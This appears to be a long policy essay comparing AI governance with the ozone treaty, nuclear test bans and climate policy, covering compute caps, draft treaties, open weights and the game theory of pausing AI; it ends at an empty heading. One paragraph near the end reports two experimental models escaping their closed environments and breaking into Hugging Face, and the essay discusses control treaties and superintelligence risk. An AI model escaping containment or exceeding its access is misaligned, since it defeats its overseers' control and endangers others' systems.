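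The technical objection to a full ban did not last. In 1959 a US Air Force seismologist testified that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would look like 5-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s seismologists knew the true number was about zero. By the late 1960s the United States could monitor underground tests as well as it had wanted to in 1963. Governments did not agree on a full ban until 1996.

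That agreement, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, bans nuclear explosions everywhere but is still not in force. By November 2026, 188 countries had signed it and 179 had ratified it, according to *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, an explainer in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. To take effect, it must be ratified by all 44 countries on a list of those with nuclear weapons or the potential to make them, and only 35 have done so. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying; the US Senate voted the treaty down in October 1999. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

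The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not taken effect, but engineers have built more than 90% of its 337 monitoring facilities. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that countries have carried out fewer than a dozen tests in the past three decades, compared with more than 2,000 since 1945. This restraint is voluntary, and in late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing. On-site inspections, which negotiators could not agree on in 1963, cannot begin until the treaty takes effect.

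### Why nobody can name a single source of carbon dioxide

Climate negotiators had no equivalent of underground testing to leave out. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific body on the subject, estimated that people released greenhouse gases equivalent to 59 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2019:

| Sector | Share of emissions | Typical sources |
|---|---|---|
| Energy supply | 34% | Coal and gas power stations, refineries, gas leaks |
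| Industry | 24% | Steel, cement, chemicals, waste |
| Farming, forestry and land use | 22% | Cleared forests, cattle, fertiliser |
| Transport | 15% | Cars, lorries, ships, aircraft |
| Buildings | 6% | Gas boilers, cooking |

(The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.)

Banning every car, lorry, ship and aircraft in the world would still leave about 85% of emissions. The largest sector, energy supply, mostly serves the others. If each sector's total includes the electricity and heat it uses, industry's share rises to 34% and buildings' share to 16%. No single product or company accounts for most of the emissions in any row of the table.

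A manufacturer could take the CFC out of a spray can and use a different propellant, or sell a pump spray or a roll-on deodorant. The customer hardly noticed. Carbon dioxide is not an ingredient that a refiner can leave out. Burning coal gives off heat because its carbon combines with oxygen:

C + O₂ → CO₂ + heat

Burning 12 tonnes of carbon produces 44 tonnes of carbon dioxide, however efficient the furnace is. An engineer can get more useful work from each tonne of fuel, or capture the gas at some expense. To avoid producing it altogether, a country has to replace the fuel, and usually also the power station, engine or boiler that burns it. Cement kilns also release carbon dioxide from the limestone they heat, so they would emit it even if they ran on clean electricity.

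Aerosols are also an awkward comparison because cutting CFCs in spray cans was the easy part of the ozone problem, and it was insufficient because growth in other uses soon offset the cuts. Even the harder uses, such as refrigerators and foam, were small compared with the world's energy system. Parker and Young, in *Tackling the climate crisis using lessons from the Montreal Protocol*, expect cutting greenhouse gases to require much wider changes in society than ending CFCs did.

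Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country sets its own emissions target and updates it every five years. It then has to decide which of the emissions in the table above to cut.

### Limiting fuel at the mine and the well

Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, argues that governments should limit the production and use of fossil fuels instead of regulating net emissions, as they do now. Legal Planet published his article, *How to Flip the Script for a Real Fossil Fuel Phaseout*, in April 2026, as more than fifty governments met in Santa Marta, Colombia, to plan an end to coal, oil and gas. Net emissions are an abstraction that governments can manipulate, he writes, since a country can promise to remove carbon dioxide from the air decades later. His limits would start near current levels and tighten in stages to zero, with temporary exemptions near the end for essential uses that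 have no alternative. A club of ambitious countries would begin without waiting for universal agreement.

Parson also disputes the usual account of the ozone treaty. He says substitutes for CFCs were not ready in 1987 and industry warned of collapse, much as oil companies do now. In his view, the threat of a phase-out changed what companies wanted. Once they believed CFCs would be phased out, they stopped defending them and invested in replacements.

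His proposal does much better than emissions targets on the first three tests. Coal, oil and gas are easy to name and weigh, and a tonne of each contains a fairly predictable amount of carbon. A limit at the mine or well covers all later burning of the fuel, just as limits on CFC production covered later leaks. There are comparatively few producers, and the research group InfluenceMap traced 80% of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement between 2016 and 2022 to 57 companies and state producers. Inspectors would find it easier to check wells, pipelines and tankers than billions of engines and boilers.

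It also passes the fourth test, though less completely. Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industrial processes made up about 64% of 2019 greenhouse gas emissions, and mines and gas wells also leak methane. Emissions from cattle, cleared forests and the limestone in cement would need other rules.

Starting with a club is the weaker part of the plan. When a few countries cut their output, the world price rises, and producers elsewhere pump more. A simple formula shows how much of the cut survives:

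fall in world use = cut × d ÷ (d + s × n)

Here *d* is the percentage by which world demand falls when the price rises by 1%, *n* is the percentage by which outside producers raise their output in response, and *s* is their share of world production. Suppose the club cuts its output by 10 million barrels of oil a day, *d* and *n* are both 0.3, and *s* is 80%. World use then falls by 10 × 0.3 ÷ 0.54, or about 5.6 million barrels a day, and outsiders replace the other 4.4 million. These values of *d* and *n* are only illustrative, but OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, had this problem in the early 1980s, when it restricted output to hold up the price while Britain, Norway and Mexico expanded theirs.

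Parson's plan would address this by cutting supply and demand in parallel. If the same countries also reduce their own consumption by 10 million barrels a day, the price need not rise, and outsiders have no new reason to pump more. That works only if the club's members are large consumers as well as large producers, and large producers have the most to lose. The United States, Saudi Arabia and Russia produce about two-fifths of the world's oil. A fossil-fuel club would also struggle to copy the ozone treaty's trade restrictions on outsiders, because almost every traded good takes fossil energy to make or move.

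The proposal has most trouble with the fifth test. By Parson's own figure, fossil fuels provide about 80% of the world's energy. He replies that whether people can afford to stop using them depends on how long they have and how hard they try. This is fair, since a slow schedule would let countries replace power stations and cars as they wear out. But CFCs were one product among many for a chemical company, which could hope to sell the replacement to the same customers. A state that lives on oil revenue has no such prospect, so a credible end date might make it fight the phase-out harder, or sell its oil faster while it still could. No large group of fossil fuel producers has tried a cap designed to reach zero, so Parson's claim that their incentives would reverse rests mainly on the ozone case.

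How bounded a problem is therefore depends partly on where governments place the rule. By regulating fossil fuel production, they could deal with a few dozen large producers instead of the billions of people who burn the fuel. But those people would still need other ways to heat their homes and travel to work, and most of the cost of the change would remain.

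## The case that computing power can be AI's CFC

Parson would limit fossil fuels at mines and wells because there are far fewer of them than engines and boilers. Some AI researchers make a similar argument about chips. Millions of people use AI models, but only a few companies can make the hardware needed to train a frontier model. Limiting that hardware could work as limiting CFC production did, by regulating a few producers instead of many users.

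In one respect the argument for acting early is stronger for AI than it was for CFCs. An old refrigerator holds a fixed amount of gas, so the harm it can do is limited. A trained model is a file, so anyone who steals or downloads it can make any number of copies. Sastry and colleagues add that the damage can spread far beyond the computer that runs the model, for example if someone used a model once to design a dangerous virus and then shared the design widely. They conclude that rules on use cannot protect people from the worst risks unless governments also regulate how developers build the models.

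### Four properties of compute

Building a model takes data, algorithms, compute and skilled people, and a government could try to control any of them. Sastry and colleagues rated each on whether outsiders can detect it, whether its owner can withhold it, whether it can be counted, and whether few suppliers provide it.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Skilled people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
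| Can be detected | High | Low | Low | Medium |
| Can be withheld | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Can be counted | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Few suppliers | High | Low | Medium | Medium |

Compute is easy to detect because it takes a lot of space and power. In 2024 the computers for a large training run contained tens of thousands of chips and drew dozens of megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of American homes. The buildings that housed them were the size of several football fields, cost up to several billion dollars, and needed permits and a large power connection.

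Whoever has the chips can withhold compute by disconnecting a user, and two people cannot use the same chip time at once. Algorithms are harder to withhold because anyone can copy them at almost no cost once researchers have published them. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, and failed.

Chips can be counted, and each has a rated speed and a known amount of memory. Talent has no comparable measure. Citation counts, for instance, favor older researchers and certain fields. Close government monitoring of scientists would also conflict with their civil liberties.

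These properties matter because compute is a major ingredient in AI progress. The compute used to train notable AI models grew about 350 million times from 2010 to 2023, doubling roughly every six months. Over the same period, the computing power that a dollar buys doubled every two to two and a half years, growing only about 40 to 90 times, so most of the growth in training compute came from developers spending more money on more chips. They did so because larger training runs had reliably produced better models, although how closely training compute tracks danger is a separate question.

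The ratings are the researchers' own judgement. The paper does not propose a ban, and its many authors disagreed about which controls on compute, if any, would be desirable.

### From the lithography machine to the data centre

The supply of advanced chips depends on a few companies at each stage. Chip factories use light to print patterns on silicon, and the finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that can print with this light, and they took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

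Most of these machines' output comes from foundries, factories that make chips to other firms' designs. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that most AI chips are made with versions of a single TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants can run. Two or three other companies make most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

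Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips. It has over 90% of the market for data centre graphics processors, according to figures from 2021 and 2023 that Sastry and colleagues cite. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out much of the data centre capacity outside China.

Supporters of a compute cap can fairly claim an advantage over the ozone treaty, because nobody could secretly copy ASML's machines the way illegal producers made CFC-11. But the concentration of the chip supply chain could weaken over time. China already produces some notable AI chips, and some analysts think factories could make advanced chips without extreme ultraviolet light, though much less efficiently. Governments have also tried to use these bottlenecks against particular countries, with mixed results.

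### The size of a training run

The size of a run depends on four numbers:

total FLOP = chips × speed × share of time in use × seconds

The usual unit of comparison is Nvidia's H100 chip, which is rated at 989 trillion FLOP per second, or almost 10¹⁵. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so suppose that they are in use 40% of the time. For 10,000 chips and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP:

- Calculation per second: 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP
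- Time needed: 10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

These chips would cost about $310 million at Scher and colleagues' 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen. They would draw about 13 megawatts, not counting cooling and most of the networking.

The same formula shows how long a smaller group of chips would take:

| Chips | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
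| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 50 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 9½ months |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 29 days |

A ban on large training runs doesn't require monitoring every computer. If inspectors can find every large group of chips, anyone using a small group would need years to complete a banned run.

### The fullest draft treaty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation. They want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI that is substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, until researchers know how to do it safely. They think superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes their treaty as an example of what governments could agree to.

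The United States and China would lead the agreement and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council. Either could veto a decision. Taiwan, where most AI chips are made, could take part without signing, as it already does with international nuclear inspections.

The draft defines superintelligence as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could test for that in advance, so the draft limits compute instead. It bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and treats an unauthorised run over the limit as an attempt to build superintelligence. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit all of its code and data beforehand and use only methods from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission.

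A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of existing models. Without it, a company could greatly improve a powerful old model while staying within the main limit. Under the draft, operations in less precise number formats also count in full, so developers couldn't make a run look smaller by switching to one.

The main limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, was already below the frontier when the draft came out. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. People could keep using those models. Scher and colleagues set the limit low to leave a margin for better training methods, and they describe their numbers as guesses that negotiators would need to revise. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Officials could also allow larger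 runs for uses they judge safe, such as self-driving cars or medicine.

#### The rules on chips

The draft would require monitoring of every group of chips with more computing power than sixteen H100s. Few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s would perform 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. These times are shorter than those in the table because Scher and colleagues assume a faster number format and 50% utilization.

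Each government would have 120 days to find all the larger clusters in its territory and place them in declared facilities. Big data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger centre and use them over the internet. Governments would update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction.

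Officials would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The Executive Council could cap yearly production to keep countries from stockpiling chips and then leaving the treaty. Members could generally trade chips with one another, but would normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders. This resembles the ozone treaty's ban on trade with non-members, and would give countries a similar reason to join.

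The Montreal Protocol left the gas in existing refrigerators alone, but old chips can go on training new models for years. Scher and colleagues argue that tracking only new chips would not be enough, even if these soon outnumbered the old ones, because the danger depends on how many unmonitored chips exist. Their treaty would therefore need a worldwide search for chips that people already own, a step the ozone negotiators avoided.

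#### The rules on research

A cap on compute would gradually stop working if researchers kept finding ways to train better models with less of it. The draft therefore restricts research too. It covers:

- methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways of spreading training across many sites, or of evading the limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

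Officials would ban some of this research and let the rest continue under monitoring. Governments would punish violations, track where former AI researchers work, and let American and Chinese officials interview them. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal unless it also advanced general abilities.

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. Their main precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen had worked it out. They think restricting AI research is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the basics.

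The proposal's limits on research are the part least like the CFC phase-out, which never restricted what chemists could study. They are also much harder to define than a limit on the number of operations. An official would have to decide whether a new method "significantly" increases a model's abilities, possibly before anyone had tried it at scale.

#### Enforcement

Members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. If these failed to stop a country or company from working towards superintelligence, members could sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, attack its data centres. The other members would agree in advance not to retaliate. A country could leave with twelve months' notice, but only after giving up or disabling its large chip clusters.

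The ozone treaty did not need the harsh enforcement that Scher and colleagues propose because it could survive some cheating, as it did with illegal CFC-11. They believe a single superintelligence built in secret could be fatal, so their treaty can't allow even one serious failure. Their argument for harsh enforcement depends on that belief, which many AI researchers do not share.

### Other proposals to cap compute

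The idea of a global cap was already circulating in 2023, when Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* that governments create a single international laboratory and ban everyone else from training models above a set amount of compute. They suggested a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.

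Cloud companies would enforce the limit at first, since they already track how much computing their customers use. Governments could later keep a directory of chips. The laboratory would begin with models no more capable than existing ones, try to prove them safe, and only then build stronger ones. It would share scientific results with all member countries, giving governments a reason to support the ban, much as the Multilateral Fund did for poorer countries in the CFC phase-out.

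Miotti (2023), then at the AI company Conjecture, drafted the ban as a legal text in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. His limit is also 10²⁴ FLOP, with safety rules starting at 10²¹. His draft is in some ways stricter than MIRI's, because countries would have to prohibit possessing and using models above the limit as well as training them, so companies would have to shut down any they were running. It also leaves more undecided, since governments would report their own chips and promise to negotiate over an inspection agency later.

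In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) focus on how to enforce a pause. They want to make illegal training runs physically difficult. Manufacturers could build chips that stop after a fixed amount of computation, need a renewed licence to keep working, or connect only to a set group of other chips. Sellers would verify their customers' identities, a registry would track each chip, and governments could limit exports and total production. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that some of these measures, particularly the changes to the chips, are not ready to use.

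| Proposal | Runs banned above | Lighter rules start at | Who could still build larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | Not specified | One international laboratory |
| Miotti | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP | Nobody, until an agency finds it safe |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | To be set and revised by experts | To be decided | Nobody during the pause |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | Nobody, apart from approved safe uses |

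All four proposals use compute as a proxy for danger and would lower the limit as training methods improve. Miotti calls the thresholds "imperfect proxies" in the treaty text and would have governments review them every year. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest basing each new limit on tests across a broad set of tasks, with regulators lowering it when a model matches earlier results using less compute. They would not make such tests the main trigger for a pause, because a test can miss a danger that nobody has thought of.

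### What supporters take from Montreal

People drafting these treaties mostly look to arms control for precedents. Miotti borrows from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite both, along with the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which countries coordinate export controls on weapons and sensitive technology. Sastry and colleagues compare compute with uranium and with the ingredients of chemical weapons.

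Scher and colleagues cite the Montreal Protocol only as evidence that a government can make its private companies obey an international agreement. After the US ratified the treaty, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to ban ozone-depleting chemicals. They don't claim that AI chips are like CFCs, or that the treaty's success makes the one they propose likely to succeed. In their view, precedents in general show that governments can put a measure into practice, but not that it will work.

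They also draw on the nuclear test bans. The 1963 treaty left out underground explosions, which they compare to dealing with the largest data centres first. They cite a 1974 treaty that capped underground tests at 150 kilotons as an example of a numerical limit on a dangerous activity, and the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which made countries scrap warships, as an example of a limit below what countries already had.

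These choices make sense, since a treaty on superintelligence would have to work between military rivals. The proposals most resemble the Montreal Protocol in their structure, with their few producers, running totals and bans on trade with outsiders. Supporters could emphasize this resemblance more than they do.

### How supporters would score a compute cap

Supporters would say that a cap clearly defines what is prohibited, because a training run is either above 10²⁴ FLOP or it isn't, and a developer can estimate its size before starting. They would admit that a run's size is only an indirect measure of its danger, whereas a kilogram of CFC-12 does a predictable amount of damage. The rules on research would define the prohibited act less clearly.

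They would also give computing power a high score for the small number of actors. Only a few firms supply the chips. In 2023, Hausenloy and colleagues quoted an estimate by the compute researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips to train a leading model, though they expected the number to grow as chips became cheaper.

Supporters are more hesitant about verification. They think governments can find large data centres, but that it is harder to know what the chips inside are doing. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) acknowledged that inspectors would struggle to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

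Whether the cap would remove most of the harm depends on when it starts. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues thought their treaty would be enough to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it immediately. They also expected it to reduce other dangers such as misuse and mass unemployment. But they warned that limiting training would not be enough once running an existing model could cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of improving AI. Governments would then have to monitor inference as well, which is more intrusive. A year later, Amodei proposed a waiting period before new models could help to develop their successors, which suggests that at least one leading developer thought models were close to this point.

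Supporters would argue that people could accept a halt because the treaty would take little away from them. The public could keep using existing models, hobbyists could keep their computers, and most data centres could stay open. But unlike CFCs, more powerful general models would have no substitute under MIRI's draft, so the world would forgo their possible benefits, perhaps for decades. Scher and colleagues list this among the drawbacks, along with losses to industry and investors, the end of America's lead in AI, and the risk that governments would abuse their new surveillance powers. They consider these drawbacks worth accepting to avoid even a 10% chance of human extinction. They also acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree, and they suggest starting with smaller steps, such as sharing information about where the chips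 are.

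## The case that AI is closer to climate change

Scher and colleagues would cap the largest training runs and let people keep using the models they already have. Other writers doubt that governments can contain AI by controlling the few companies that do such runs. Most don't mention climate change, but they describe a similar problem, in which AI spreads through the whole economy, many people can do harm with it, and nobody can easily give it up. Their reasons are quite different, and a reader could accept one and reject the rest.

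### Pausing electricity in 1880

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, which aims to automate work, thinks a common defense of pausing AI will sound less convincing as AI accounts for more of the economy. Supporters of a pause often say that they favor new technology and are making a single exception. In simple growth models, AI that can replace human labor makes economies grow about ten times as fast. An economy growing at 2% a year is 1.2 times as large after ten years, while one growing at 20% is 6.2 times as large. Most inventions and most gains in living standards would then come from AI, so halting it would halt nearly all other progress. Barnett compares this to pausing electricity in 1880, when it was one technology among many.

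The comparison with electricity is a good guide to what people would give up under a long ban on AI. Hardly anyone used electric power in 1880, so people at the time would have lost very little from a ban, and they could not have listed the washing machines and radios that their grandchildren would go without. Governments in 1987 knew what CFCs were used for, but a government considering a permanent limit on AI does not know what it would be giving up and may well underestimate it.

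But the history of electricity also gives some support to a slowdown. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, draws on the work of the economic historian Paul David. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, electricity barely showed up in productivity figures. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers, so their own habits held them back more than the quality of generators did.

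The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) applies this to AI. It cites a survey in which 88% of organisations had used AI in at least one part of their business in 2025, though in almost every part fewer than 10% used AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Generative AI accounted for only 5.7% of working hours by August 2025. The article also mentions an experiment in which experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI, but they used tools from early 2025, so the result is poor evidence about the tools of late 2026.

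The main answer to Barnett is therefore that a limit on the largest training runs would leave ordinary AI use alone. The equivalent in 1880 would have been to limit the size of new generators while letting everyone go on wiring houses. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a character who supports a pause explains that the United States and China would both slow the training of new models but keep running existing ones. Employees of the leading Western AI companies have asked for something similarly narrow. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that about 1,300 of them signed a statement asking for the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

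One reader told Barnett that growth would pass 5% a year even if basic AI progress stopped in 2027, because companies would keep adapting existing models to robots. Barnett doubted it. He said most supporters of a pause want to limit the supply of AI chips, which robot makers also need, partly to generate training data in simulation. This is a fair objection to a cap on chip production, but a weaker one to a cap that applies only to very large training runs. The AI that might multiply growth tenfold does not exist yet, and either cap is meant to prevent it, at least for a time. The lost growth would be small at first and increase every year the cap lasted.

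Whether slower growth is justified depends on how dangerous AI is. Another reader told Barnett that people should accept it if doing so notably reduced the chance of everyone being killed. Barnett thinks that chance is credible but small. He also denies that AI is unique, arguing that farming destroyed the world that hunter-gatherers knew. A critic replied that the first farmers expected their own children to benefit from farming. Nobody in 1880 had serious grounds to fear that electricity would end humanity, so comparing AI to electricity helps to estimate AI's benefits but not its risks.

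### Harm that arises in use

Narayanan and Kapoor expect slower change than Barnett does. They think that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that its benefits and risks both arise when people use it. If so, a rule on training would regulate the wrong activity and would not remove most of the harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which criminals trick people into revealing their passwords. The attacker has an AI model search social media for a company's employees and write each of them a friendly message, then logs in with whatever passwords come back. Nothing in the request for a persuasive email reveals whether it is for a fraud or a sales campaign, because only the attacker's own software contains the whole plan. Stopping models from writing such emails would also stop honest users. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead strengthen defences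 such as email filters and browsers that block fake websites. For biological weapons, they would screen orders for dangerous materials, which would also catch terrorists who had never used AI.

They use "nonproliferation" for policies that try to limit who can obtain powerful AI, including export controls, licences and bans on open weights. They think such policies will not work for long, because the methods are widely known, a wealthy state can easily pay for a training run, and criminals can ignore a licence. As capable models became easier to build, governments would need harsher measures to keep the restrictions working.

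They also think nonproliferation would do damage. If a few companies supplied everyone with models, a flaw in one model would affect thousands of products, much as computer worms spread in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. A country that relied on secrecy would also have little protection if somebody leaked a model.

The alternative is to have several defences, so that an attack has to get past all of them. A commenter in a 2023 online debate gave an illustrative example in which a model breaks a rule 10% of the time and a second check misses 20% of the violations, so violations get through 2% of the time (0.1 × 0.2). A third check that missed 10% would reduce this to 0.2%. The calculation assumes that the checks fail independently, but the commenter proposed having the model check its own output. A model could easily miss its own violations, and then far more than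 2% would get through. An email filter and a bank's fraud department have less in common, so they are less likely to fail together.

Narayanan and Kapoor's approach, which they call resilience, includes paying people who report security flaws, protecting whistleblowers and encouraging competition between AI suppliers. Many agencies and companies would have to act, as they do in road safety and climate policy. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect resilience to cost much less than strict nonproliferation, and they point out that people made the internet safer without restricting access to computers. So AI risk could lack a bounded lever and still not require changes as large as ending the use of fossil fuels.

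They acknowledge that their argument depends on AI remaining a tool that people control. If future AI were superintelligent, they write, nonproliferation would be appealing and possibly necessary, and some of their own proposals, such as promoting open models, could make that AI harder to control. They recommend going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course.

#### Replies to critics

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) extended the argument to AI that improves itself. They wrote that many of the limits on an AI system lie outside it, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, a better model would still need someone to give it access to a laboratory.

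The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) discussed their essay in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. He agreed that AI would affect jobs slowly but was much more worried than they were about its dangers, because new models can develop abilities their developers did not expect. He thought this might justify government bans on releasing some products.

The reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, separates two arguments that readers had often run together. Slow adoption protects workers, but it does not protect anyone from attackers, who can use a new tool without first reorganising an office. The danger of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers could have the upper hand for a while, as they did when 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping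 sites in the early days of the internet, and that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. But they say publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best private ones, so restrictions can give defenders only a few months.

They add that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. Sastry and colleagues would disagree, since they regard chips as such a bottleneck. The disagreement is partly about which activity to control. Advanced chips are a bottleneck for training a new frontier model, but much less so for running one that somebody has already released.

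*AI as Normal Technology* also assumes that testing will catch most faults, because an unreliable system would fail in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. In July 2026 two experimental OpenAI models escaped their closed environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Business Standard's *Pacing the AI frontier* (2026) says the breach "concentrated minds" on the possibility of worse disasters. The public was not yet using these models, so rules on public use would not have prevented it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that OpenAI had in effect deployed the models by letting them act on computers, and should have contained them better. This is reasonable, but only a few companies run such experiments, so a rule on these experiments would be fairly close to a bounded lever.

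The critique *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that gradual effects do not show that AI resembles earlier technologies. Its author still thinks Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about policy, because a country that slowed its own AI would weaken its defences while its adversaries strengthened their attacks.

### What open weights do to a rule on developers

Once a developer has published a model's weights, harm from its use becomes much harder to control. Closing a CFC factory ended its supply, but shutting down the developer would not delete the copies people already have.

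A regulator can require a company that keeps its model weights private to refuse certain requests or cut off a customer. The company can do neither after an open release, so the regulator has to find the users. A regulator can still require a licence before release, but it cannot undo a mistaken approval once the weights are public. Licensing in one country also does little if a developer elsewhere publishes a similar model that anyone can download.

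A worldwide cap on training runs is less vulnerable to the publication of weights because it stops a model from being built in the first place. Open-weight developers need large training runs to reach the frontier, so the cap would apply to them too. It would not affect models already in circulation, which is one reason its supporters want it to start early.

Any rule against open release would face strong opposition. In an open letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August, supporters of open weights argue that American leadership in AI depends on an open ecosystem that spreads into every sector. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2026), in *Beyond the Binary*, favor openness where people can manage the risks responsibly. They warn that without the ability to monitor and respond to misuse, "even well-intentioned openness can undermine safety".

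Anthropic fears that an authoritarian government could use powerful models to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. It says the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret and given only to the Chinese army. No rule on public use or release would prevent that, so anyone who shares this fear has a reason to prefer controls on chips or training.

### Nothing to replace it with

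When manufacturers stopped using CFCs, households bought refrigerators that used a different gas. Grey and Segerie list identifiable alternatives among the conditions that made the Montreal Protocol work, along with scientific agreement and financial help for poorer countries. A state that gives up its frontier models has no such alternative, because much of what it wants from them is a lead over its rivals, which a slightly worse model would not provide, though it would still be useful.

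The lack of a substitute makes any agreement harder to keep. Jehn's *The success and failure of the Montreal Protocol*, again drawing on Barrett, explains that if countries knew exactly how much pollution would cause a climate catastrophe, each would have good reason to stay below that amount as long as the others did. Because the amount is uncertain, each is tempted to assume there is still room for its own emissions.

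We can apply the same reasoning to AI, since nobody knows which model would be the first to cause a disaster. Suppose two rival states agree to a limit. If only one breaks it, that state gains 10 points and the other loses 10. If one or both break it, there is also some chance of a disaster in which each state loses 100 points. The table gives the average result for one of the states.

| What happens | 5% chance of disaster | 20% chance of disaster |
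|---|---|---|
| Both keep the limit | 0 | 0 |
| Only this state breaks it | +5 | −10 |
| Only the rival breaks it | −15 | −30 |
| Both break it | −5 | −20 |

With a 20% chance of disaster, a state that trusts its rival does best by keeping the limit. With a 5% chance, it does better by breaking the limit whatever its rival does, so both states break it and end up with −5 when they could have had 0. The switch comes at 10%, which is the advantage divided by the loss from the disaster. The numbers are invented, but they show why a substitute matters. A country that broke the CFC rules gained little once a good replacement was available, so even a modest shared danger could hold the agreement together. At either risk level, a state that expects its rival to cheat does better by cheating too, so even an agreement that both sides want depends on verification.

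*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that research that made AI systems safe would not remove the competitive pressure to build them faster, and that developers can move software work abroad more easily than a manufacturer can move a factory. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, predicted in 2023 that if only some countries paused, others would invest more to get ahead while they could. Similarly, a fossil-fuel club's cuts encourage producers outside it to pump more oil.

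The usual reply is that almost nobody is asking for one country to pause alone. The supporter in *Every Debate On Pausing AI* has to keep repeating that the proposal is for the United States and China to stop together, with each allowed to monitor the other's data centres. A lead is a relative advantage, so neither state falls behind if both stop. The supporter adds that China has more reason to accept a pause because it is losing the race. If so, the United States would be giving up more, which the table leaves out.

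How much a state gives up also depends on how long a lead lasts. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* suggests that the first company to build a self-improving AI might gain only a month or two before others caught up, and reports that Chinese models have stayed a few months behind American ones. Leads that short would be worth less, so governments might be more willing to trade them away. If Anthropic is right that a lead could become permanent military superiority, the advantage in the table would be far larger than 10, and the agreement would be much harder to keep. In an essay calling for the industry to slow down, Amodei called China the "toughest dilemma", according to Business Standard. The money already committed adds to the pressure, as major AI companies issued about $320 billion in bonds in 2026.

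Ordinary users are better placed than states, since today's models are a good substitute for most of what people do with AI.

### Was the ozone problem too easy?

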